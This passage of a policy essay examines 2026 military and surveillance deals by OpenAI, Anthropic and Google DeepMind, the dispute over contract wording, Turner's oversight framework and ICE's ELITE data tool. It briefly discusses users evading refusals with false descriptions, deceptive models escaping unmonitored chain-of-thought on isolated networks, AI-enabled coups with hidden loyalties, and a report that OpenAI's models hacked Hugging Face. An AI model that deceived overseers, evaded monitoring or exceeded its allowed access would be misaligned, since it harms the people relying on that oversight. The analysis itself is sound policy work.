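The comparison with Anthropic is also doubtful. According to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's government models had classifiers that could refuse or flag requests, and its own engineers helped deploy them. Anthropic also had written limits. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders don't know whether its contract guaranteed the technical measures or the Pentagon merely allowed them.

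The ban on edge devices keeps the model from running inside a drone, but a model in a distant data center could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended much of the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). In the discussion of his post on LessWrong, he said he had never thought it realistic for a large model in the cloud to power a killer drone. He thought OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, which the published limits allow.

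### The contract before and after its amendment

OpenAI published part of the contract on February 28 and amended it on March 2, after employees and outsiders objected.

| Subject | Original wording | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking" with purchased personal data |
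| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless OpenAI signs a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The original surveillance clause gave little protection, because almost any rule would make monitoring "constrained". Transformer also found that OpenAI's staff had made mistakes about the law. Mulligan claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze bulk data on Americans, although its Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data without warrants.

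The amendment directly addressed purchased data. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but noted that it did nothing about weapons. Lawyers and employees still worried that words like "deliberate" would permit surveillance the government described as incidental, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

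If the amendment means what OpenAI says, the Pentagon agreed at a supplier's request to give up a use of data that its agencies had considered lawful. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that companies should not restrict lawful uses. If the Pentagon instead reads it as merely restating the law, the amendment protects Americans much less than OpenAI claims.

The clause on weapons has another weakness, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not prevent this. "Lawful" normally means lawful at the time of use. The contract cites a 2023 Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons, but they read this as describing the directive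 without promising to keep following the 2023 version if the Pentagon changes it. Contracts that fix the law at the date of signing usually say so explicitly, and OpenAI published no such clause.

Some of their precedents are a poor match for OpenAI's contract. In 1871 a railroad gave an injured couple free passes for life, Congress later banned free passes, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the railroad no longer had to honor them. In that case, a new law forbade what the contract had promised. With OpenAI's contract, the fear is that new rules will permit more than the old ones did. The Pentagon could then keep a promise to stay within the older, stricter rules without breaking any law. Their reading of the contract's wording is much stronger evidence. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, came to a similar view and called the text that followed the all-lawful-use language "window dressing".

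### The charge of "safety theater"

Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to Anthropic staff that leaked to The Information in early March. He called safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work, according to The Decoder. A model can't determine whether a person will review its answer before someone acts on it, whether the data it analyzes came from Americans, or whether an agency bought the data from a broker. A user can get around a refusal by describing the data falsely. Amodei added that Hegseth could unilaterally change the policy on human control of weapons.

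He wrote the memo as an angry competitor. It also accused Altman of lying and called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", and Fortune (2026) reported that he apologized for it. His technical point would also apply to Claude's safeguards, which is a reason to want enforceable contract terms in addition to technical safeguards.

Barak answered that safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because an agency would have to evade them repeatedly without being noticed. If a filter flagged one surveillance query in every 1,000, an agency that ran 10,000 of them would set off about ten flags, which OpenAI's engineers might well notice. But if the filter also flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary queries, the engineers couldn't use the flags to distinguish surveillance from ordinary use.

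A commenter on LessWrong made essentially this objection, arguing that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis and that OpenAI would be trying to detect it for the first time in a classified setting, possibly without keeping records of the queries. The commenter thought it was a big stretch to give OpenAI even a 50% chance of stopping a Pentagon that acted in bad faith. Barak agreed that the problem differed from detecting misuse in biology or hacking, but thought the same general methods would help.

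OpenAI had written that it was "confident" its safeguards would prevent both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but on March 4 its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said that the terms of the safeguards were still being negotiated.

### What OpenAI's employees said

Barak would have preferred OpenAI to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying. He defended the deal by arguing that voters can still replace an elected government that fights a war he opposes, but may lose that ability if it uses AI to spy on its citizens and stay in power. This is a better reason for Altman's exception than Altman gave, because it explains why a company might defer to the government on war but refuse to help with domestic surveillance. A critic replied that this argument left people outside the United States with no protection, since they can't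 vote out the government that attacks them.

Others at the company defended the contract itself. Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* quotes one who thought the deal quite likely gave more guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons than Anthropic had ever had, but who admitted not knowing all the details of Anthropic's terms.

Research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted independent lawyers to analyze the new wording, Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. An anonymous employee told Gold that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China but thought the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. She said that surveillance without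 judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

Much of this criticism concerned speed, secrecy and wording, and critics could make it while still accepting the principle that companies should defer to elected governments. Altman conceded the point about speed and said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also told staff at the March 3 meeting that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Anthropic had the same theory of influence, which depends on having a technical lead.

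### The July principles

OpenAI gave its fullest statement of the argument in July 2026, after listening sessions with employees and advice from David Kris, an outside national security expert. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced principles that also cover the Pentagon deal. In them, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". It also acknowledged that AI could concentrate a government's power. It promised to push for better rules where the law is underdeveloped, and accepted that some laws might have to change before a use was appropriate. This means OpenAI would sometimes hold back a use that was still legal, which concedes much of the objection about outdated law.

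The principles allow much more military work than OpenAI's 2024 policy did. They don't exclude offensive operations or help with targeting. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision about every action. People could decide in advance what kind of target a system may attack, where, and for how long. For example, a commander could send out drones to destroy any missile launcher they find in a certain valley for six hours. Nobody would approve the individual attacks, so these would be fully autonomous weapons in the usual sense, yet the principles might permit them after close review. OpenAI says the February ban on directing autonomous weapons still applies to its Pentagon contract, but a later contract could allow more without violating the principles.

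OpenAI's reply to the problem of secrecy is to strengthen the public bodies that oversee the military. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it promised them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products, and said they would keep control of their findings. This follows from the deference argument, since a government is accountable only if somebody can inspect what it does. But better tools won't help inspectors who lack access to the classified records, and OpenAI can't grant that access. In February, Mulligan said the contract committed the Pentagon to giving OpenAI itself visibility into how the military used the models, but under the July principles, the company's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

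## Google DeepMind's reversal and the staff who contested it

Google DeepMind started with a much stricter rule than OpenAI or Anthropic. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Former DeepMind safety researcher Alex Turner quotes this wording from co-founder Demis Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). The promise would have ruled out even the intelligence analysis that Evan Hubinger defended at Anthropic.

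Hassabis told Wired in 2015 that the terms also covered surveillance, according to TechYes' *Google ai principles weapons surveillance*. Both descriptions come from him, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition had a time limit or who could enforce it. Its scope became even less clear in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. The combined unit built Gemini, the model the Pentagon may now use on classified networks. Mowshowitz calls the sale a cautionary tale in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

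### From exclusions to a weighing of benefits and risks

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, announced new AI principles without the 2018 exclusions for weapons and surveillance. The Next Web reported that they cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". OpenAI had said much the same four months earlier. But a company could accept this argument and still keep its ban on weapons, because a democracy can lead in AI without help from every company on every project.

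Hassabis gave fuller reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many companies now offered capable models and that much of the technology had become a commodity. He also thought Western democratic values were under threat, so Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

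These reasons fit together poorly. If language models are a commodity, the military loses very little when Google refuses to sell it one, but Google also has nothing unique to offer. Hassabis could answer that the duty applies where DeepMind has rare expertise, and his examples were defenses against cyberattacks and biological attacks. That duty would be much narrower than a duty to supply a general model for any lawful purpose.

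He told Axios that the benefits of any military work would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". In 2018 Google had applied almost the same test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but not to weapons. In effect, the company extended the most flexible part of its old principles to everything.

Google's leaders defended this approach at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported on the meeting on March 20, according to Claw Times. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, said the "north star" was whether benefits substantially exceeded risks, and that the company had a "robust process" for deciding. According to TechSpot, he also told staff that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis said he was comfortable with this and thought Google had a responsibility to work with democratically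 elected governments. The leaders' examples were again cybersecurity and biosecurity, neither of which resembles the general permission that Google gave the Pentagon three months later.

### Turner's campaign inside the company

Turner resigned over that permission. He left on June 9, 2026, and published a long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July. He had first objected to Google's sales to immigration agencies and then, in February, to the Pentagon's demand for terms allowing all lawful uses.

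Turner reasoned that Google could easily survive losing a hundred ordinary engineers, but not a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition asking Dean to act, most of them within a day or two. Turner preferred to rely on one person because he thought the company could break up a group by offering some members large bonuses to stay.

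In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner says he introduced Dean to the brief and recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed it. Later that month, The New York Times reported that the brief had added to some officials' fears that Google might agree to a deal and then back out, as it had with Maven. If so, the employees affected the negotiations for a while, but by making Google look unreliable rather than by improving the terms.

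Turner wanted Dean to tell chief executive Sundar Pichai that he would leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. The two men had lunch on March 17. Turner does not reveal what Dean said, except that he did not take up a proposal to head a new oversight body. On April 1 Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate his plan. By Turner's account, the senior staff passed him to junior colleagues who liked the plan, then never gave him an answer. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. He thought it would, because it had many government contracts and faced antitrust cases that gave the administration power over it.

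He also sought help from outside. Stuart Russell, a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons, chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Turner writes that the association's leaders promised at its February conference in Paris to poll members on a statement supporting Anthropic, but that neither the poll nor the statement followed. He accepts that there was little time before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, but Google did not sign for another two months.

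### The framework he proposed

Turner's plan was a 25-page set of contract limits and oversight rules, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. He wanted a counteroffer that Google could make to the Pentagon, so he left most defense work alone. Logistics, translation, cyber operations, missile defense and much intelligence analysis could all go ahead. He proposed two limits:

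- **Targeting.** An identifiable person must form an independent judgment about each use of force. A system that proposes targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly would fail, even if an officer approved every one.
- **Profiling.** Nobody may use the company's AI to pick individuals out of bulk data, including purchased data, unless there is already a specific reason to investigate them. Analysis of people in the United States would need a judge's approval.

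Both limits are broader than Anthropic's. The targeting limit would cover a reviewer who has 12 minutes for each of hundreds of proposed targets, and the profiling limit would give people abroad some protection. Turner regrets that his petition to Dean asked for protection only for Americans.

A review body of seven would check contracts against these limits. Four members would come from AI research, two from the unit that sells to governments, and one would be an independent expert from outside those groups. The body could not block a contract, but an annual report to all of the company's AI staff would record how often the chief executive had overridden its findings. Leaders who wanted to change the body's powers would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner designed this to prevent the company from weakening the limits as quietly as it had dropped the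 2018 exclusions.

The Pentagon would probably have objected most to his rules on where the models could run. Any use involving targeting or profiling would have to stay in a cloud that the company could monitor and suspend. On isolated military networks, the company would provide only models from which it had removed those abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worth the effort. A company would find it hard to verify that the removal was this thorough, and a military that wanted a general model for classified planning would have little use for such a limited one.

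### The letter and the April 2026 agreement

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to the organizers' statement in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They also pointed out that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*).

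Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. It would have excluded uses that his own framework allowed, but employees could easily have told whether the company was keeping to it.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed that there was a deal, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. The detailed terms come from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify, as The Jerusalem Post notes. They reportedly include the following:

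| Subject | Reported term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Any lawful government purpose" | Google does not approve individual uses |
| Surveillance and weapons | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons; the sentence ends "without appropriate human oversight and control" | States an expectation without clearly creating an obligation |
| Government decisions | Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Google can't stop a lawful use it dislikes |
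| Safeguards | Google helps adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | The model's refusals give little independent protection |

Lawyers usually read "should not" as a recommendation and "shall not" as a duty. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the parties did not rule out human-supervised mass surveillance of Americans, even as an aspiration. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google spokesperson Jenn Crider used similar wording when she said the company remained committed to these limits.

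Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had welcomed OpenAI's amendment on surveillance, told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even that guarantee. OpenAI also says it kept control of its safeguards, which Google did not (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

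Turner also sees a risk of losing control of the AI itself. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. He expects that nobody with the right training will do this on the military's isolated networks, where a deceptive model would have access to important systems with little supervision. This is one of the few objections to defense work that follows directly from the safety community's main concern. The objection depends on how the Pentagon supervises the models, which Turner doesn't know, and he hopes the military will develop the necessary expertise.

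### What rests on Turner's word

Some of Turner's story has independent support, but much of what he says about the company's leaders does not.

| Part of the account | Evidence besides Turner's word |
|---|---|
| The petition to Dean | The New York Times also reported on it |
| Dean's support for Anthropic | The legal brief is public |
| Managers' assurances that Google would not sign | None |
| Hassabis's referral of the framework, and the policy staff's silence | None |
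| Experts' praise for the framework | None; he doesn't name them |
| Dean never threatened to resign | None; Turner infers this from the weak terms |

Turner has an interest in presenting his plan as practical and his managers as evasive. But he reports several things that don't help his case, such as his own mistake in the petition, and he published the framework for others to judge.

Google has defended the deal without responding to these details. Kent Walker, who runs global affairs for its parent company, wrote to staff that continued engagement with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing government contracts and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns,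 the Chinese news site Guancha reported. That statement was a reply to staff critics in general, and it leaves open whether anyone senior ever assessed Turner's proposal.

### Supporting a democracy without accepting all its terms

Turner thinks Google's leaders offered a false choice between helping democracies and refusing to work with them. He assumes for the sake of argument that authoritarian countries will win if the United States doesn't adopt autonomous weapons, but says a company could still supply AI for the uses it considers justified and decline the rest. The claim that democracies should lead in AI doesn't require a supplier to let officials compile profiles of peaceful critics.

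This is hard to dispute logically. Amodei reached the same conclusion from similar beliefs about China, and he refused the Pentagon's terms.

The best reply is that Google may have had to choose between accepting "any lawful use" and doing no classified work at all, because officials were demanding those terms from every supplier. Turner himself agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. The government had also just blacklisted Anthropic, and Google had so much other government business that it had good reason to fear the same treatment. Its executives could reasonably think that refusing would cost the company a great deal without protecting anyone.

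The reply explains why Google might sign a deal, but not why it accepted terms this weak. The Pentagon had given OpenAI a written limit on surveillance in March, after staff and outsiders protested. It also wanted several suppliers, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said at the time of the Google deal that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing". Google probably had enough leverage to ask for at least what OpenAI had obtained. Perhaps it asked and the Pentagon refused, but neither side has said so.

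Turner adds that Google could have walked away, or formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI before the Pentagon split them. By April the second option was mostly gone because OpenAI had signed two months earlier. He also points out that even a company under pressure can sign and then lobby Congress for legal limits, which would bind its competitors too.

### Case-by-case judgment

After Google dropped the exclusions in its 2018 AI principles, Hassabis insisted that the company's principles had not changed. Turner answers that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Nobody can break a promise to weigh the benefits when the time comes. The 2018 principles had real consequences because they named things Google would not do, and employees could hold the company to them.

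Defenders of case-by-case weighing can reply that fixed rules handle unexpected cases badly. A flat ban on weapons might exclude a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city. Turner accepts some of this, since under his framework the company would judge human control of weapons one use at a time. But reviewers would apply a written standard, and staff would learn how often leaders had overruled the reviewers. He therefore objects mainly to judgment without a standard or a record.

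There is also evidence that Google's process can stop a project. In early 2026 the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones and was among the successful bidders, but it withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records. Google instead cited a lack of resources and said it wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective (BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*).

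Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had applied to the same contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its limits. So on this project Google ended up more cautious than the company Turner holds up as an example, and he credits Google for withdrawing.

But the reviewers could see what a drone swarm was for. Under an all-lawful-use agreement, they make one decision about thousands of uses they will never see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military puts a model to 100 uses, of which 99 do 1 unit of good each and one does 40 units of harm. A company that reviewed each use would approve the 99 and refuse the harmful one. A company that reviews the whole agreement finds 99 units of benefit against 40 of harm, which passes the test, so the harmful use is approved too. The test that Lue described in January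 may have worked for the drone contest, but the April agreement left reviewers with very little to apply it to.

The 2018 pledge, which Hassabis and Dean both signed, raises a similar difficulty. A signer could say that selling a general model for lawful purposes does not support autonomous weapons, especially when the contract discourages using the model for them. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. Turner thinks this reasoning is willful blindness, because the Pentagon has said that it wants such weapons and Google gave up the right to object. He wants signers to explain how they are keeping the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or resign. A signer with a good explanation could give it with little difficulty.

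### Influence without a binding term

Hassabis's theory is that a cautious person can influence a powerful company by building trust. He first tried to secure DeepMind's independence through a formal structure with its own board, but Pichai refused. According to Turner, Hassabis later told his biographer that he had stopped looking for arrangements that needed no trust and had put his energy into "creating real trust", so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

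OpenAI's history gives that doubt some support. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its full legal authority to fire Sam Altman, but he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, plus those of owning shares in the company and being friends with colleagues, and that outsiders can see even less of what the executive does.

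Turner then asks what Hassabis achieved by having a seat at the table. As far as outsiders know, Google's agreement with the Pentagon had no binding terms on surveillance or weapons. Turner doubts that insiders will ever obtain such terms if they couldn't in a case this important.

The lack of a binding term in the deal is reasonable evidence against the insiders' influence, but how strong it is depends on what the Pentagon would have conceded to anyone. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that DeepMind's leaders have real influence. If influential leaders would win a binding term 60% of the time, and leaders without influence 10% of the time, a deal without one lowers that chance to about 31%. If the Pentagon was so stubborn that even influential leaders would succeed only 15% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. OpenAI's amendment suggests that the Pentagon could be moved,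 which favors Turner.

Insiders can also have influence without winning a binding term. Someone at DeepMind may have helped stop the drone bid. Without cautious people involved, Google might have signed sooner or left out the language on surveillance and weapons. Turner considers the terms close to the worst he had imagined, but he concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. He also learned that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, worked hard to stop the deal. But outsiders can't count concessions they don't see, and an executive who achieved nothing could claim to have won some. Google's promise to adjust its safeguards on request also removed one of the less visible ways researchers might have limited military use.

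Even a binding term might have achieved less than Turner hopes. Lawfare notes that many of these Pentagon deals reportedly use a flexible type of agreement outside the normal federal contracting rules. Under such an agreement, the parties have only the protections and dispute procedures they negotiate. A firm "shall not" would be much more effective if Google could also check how the military used Gemini and had somewhere to take a complaint.

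Personal trust is also a weak safeguard because the trusted person can leave or change roles. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. He wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he still works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Google announced the same day that Dean was leaving to found a startup with three colleagues, and said that the two moves were unconnected (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). Turner added a note to his essay welcoming Dean's exit as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the Pentagon deal.

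Turner's framework would have faced the same problem, because he gave the chief scientist, who was then Dean, the power to appoint the review body. But under his plan, if the chief scientist left, the body's chair would take over that role, and the limits and the annual report would remain in place.

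## Whether the argument holds when democracies use AI on their own citizens

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want AI companies to support democratic governments. They rely, to different degrees, on the premise that people can trust a democracy with powerful AI because voters can remove its leaders, courts can block unlawful orders, and legislators and journalists can find out what officials are doing. In 2026 the US government used AI and large data systems in a mass deportation campaign, and the Pentagon reportedly wanted to analyze bulk data on Americans. These cases test the premise more directly than comparisons with China do.

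### Restraints that depend on people

Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt the premise. He fears that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that keep its armed forces and intelligence agencies from turning on the population, because AI tools need so few people to operate them. His American examples of these safeguards are the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military to enforce the law at home. He says some safeguards are already gradually eroding in some democracies, though he doesn't say which.

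To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a president wants officials to secretly compile a list of opponents to arrest, and each official has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If the job takes 200 officials, the chance that all of them go along is just under 2%. If AI does most of the work and only five officials are needed, the chance is about 90%. Real officials influence one another, since one refusal can encourage others and one firing can frighten them, but a secret is generally easier to keep when it needs fewer people.

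In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways that AI could help. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty that survives testing. A few people could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design. The plotters could be heads of government, military officers or executives of an AI company.

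Davidson and his coauthors fear a loyal AI workforce, and their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. The first remedy conflicts with what the military wants from suppliers. A model that rarely refuses is closer to that loyal workforce, but the military has a good reason to ask for one, since a model that refuses valid orders could get soldiers killed. A developer would have to train the model to tell a valid order from an illegal one, which human officers also find hard.

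Davidson and his coauthors are mostly concerned with AI more capable than the models labs were selling in 2026, and nobody has reported an attempted coup that relied on AI. So their analysis is more useful for deciding what labs should avoid building into a government than for judging what governments have done so far.

### Data systems in US immigration enforcement

The best-documented domestic case is ELITE, a tool that Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) draws on internal ICE materials that the news site 404 Media obtained in January. According to those materials, ELITE can map possible deportation targets, generate a dossier on each person, and score how likely an address is to be current. It uses government databases, private data brokers and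 the open internet.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE more modestly. It says the tool produces "normalized address data", which presumably means putting addresses from different databases into one format, and that it should not be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. Sworn testimony suggests a larger role. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official who said in an Oregon case that officers would choose a denser area over a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there. Skinner also reports that Palantir's manual warned against using the software to rank locations by how many people ICE might detain there.

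The difference between these descriptions has legal consequences. White House rules require agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, so the department that uses the tool also decided how closely anyone had to check it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think the law may also have required ICE to notify people before acting on data matched across agencies, but the public record has too little detail to show whether that requirement applies. It also doesn't show how accurate ELITE is or how much it influences arrests.

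*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the ELITE app appeared on officers' phones during the enforcement surge in Minneapolis last winter. ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees, and officials told Loftus that new officers could use the app before passing background checks. The government never published a privacy assessment that the law requires.

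The ICE case only partly fits Amodei's worry about AI that needs very few people. ICE expanded its workforce and its software at the same time, so plenty of people could still have refused an order or talked to a reporter, and several did talk to Loftus. But human restraint also depends on who the people are, and an agency can weaken it by hiring quickly and vetting recruits less, even if it replaces no one with AI.

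### What the suppliers provide

Palantir has worked with ICE since 2014 and in 2025 won a contract worth almost $30 million for a broader system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. ICE awarded the contract without competitive bidding, citing urgency and Palantir's unique ability to deliver. Engelberg-Nolan and her coauthors point out that an agency's dependence on a supplier can become its reason for never considering another.

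The connection to frontier labs is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Palantir, which brought Claude onto classified networks, also helps ICE track down migrants. That doesn't show that ICE used Claude, and none of these accounts identifies a frontier lab's model in ELITE.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are involved as cloud suppliers. Turner found that Google sold cloud services to DHS agencies and thought the other two companies were more deeply involved. A cloud contract may cover only storage and ordinary computing, so it isn't evidence that a company's AI helps choose whom to arrest. But because of such a contract, an employee who objects to the deportation campaign may be supporting it without working on anything that looks like enforcement.

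The law professor Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, argues that automated enforcement sidesteps the institutions meant to hold officials accountable. She contrasts it with a bill that two members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's models hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security shut down certain powerful private AI models in an emergency, while in her view there is no kill switch for the automated enforcement of the secretary's own department.

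### The Minneapolis killings

On January 7, 2026, ICE agent Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis (Wild and Riess, 2026, *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*). On January 24, federal officers killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Both were US citizens. Public reporting does not tie AI to either death. Officers had ELITE on their phones during the same surge, but that doesn't show that it led anyone to Good or Pretti.

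The killings still changed how some lab staff thought about their employers' customers. Jeff Dean of Google and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who said he rarely comments on politics, condemned Pretti's death, according to Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026). Turner started the Google campaign that later took up the Pentagon deal. By February 6, more than 900 Google employees had asked the company to cut ties with DHS (Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026)).

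The aftermath of the shootings is probably more informative than the shootings themselves for someone deciding whether to trust American institutions with AI. Marcelo and Boone reported in July, in *Feds turn over evidence in Renee Good and Alex Pretti killings*, that state prosecutors in Minnesota received key federal evidence only after months of delay. The criminal investigations were still open on October 1, according to *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026). Good's family filed two lawsuits that day.

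In defense of the premise, few autocracies would let local prosecutors investigate federal agents or let a family sue the government. But if institutions take most of a year to examine these killings in the street, they will probably take longer to examine a decision hidden in a database.

The companies were mostly silent. Axios asked more than a dozen of them about Pretti's death, protest surveillance and executives' attendance at a White House event, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those that didn't reply. Amodei had warned that same month that large technology companies' financial ties to the government were already making companies reluctant to criticize it. This reluctance weakens a restraint the premise partly depends on, because large suppliers are among the few private organizations with enough power to object.

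### The Pentagon's reported interest in bulk data

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon linked a frontier model more directly to Americans' data. People briefed on the talks told The New York Times that Emil Michael wanted Anthropic to let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyze unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing. Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude this way, and the talks ended.

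The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* gives a longer list of what the data "could include", such as chatbot questions, search histories and credit card purchases. The list doesn't show what the Pentagon requested. Both accounts concern what officials wanted in a negotiation, and neither shows that the Pentagon ran this analysis with any lab's model.

The Pentagon has publicly denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it calls illegal. Both the denial and the reports could be true, because officials may not count analyzing purchased data as surveillance. Agencies do buy such data. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a letter from Senator Ron Wyden that lists the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection among agencies that have bought phone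 location data, browsing data or both.

### How lawful records become a profile

An agency can combine three kinds of records to learn a great deal about a teacher in a city with a million phones, even if it has no reason to suspect her of anything.

| Record | How the agency gets it | What it shows alone | What the combination shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Buys it from a broker, labeled with an advertising number and no name | One phone spends its nights on a certain block and its days at a certain school | Property records and the school's website supply her name |
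| Browsing history | Buys it with the same advertising number | Somebody read about union organizing and treatment for depression | She did |
| Public recordings | Records conversations on the street | An unknown woman criticized a deportation raid at 6:10 p.m. | Her phone was on that corner at 6:10 p.m. |

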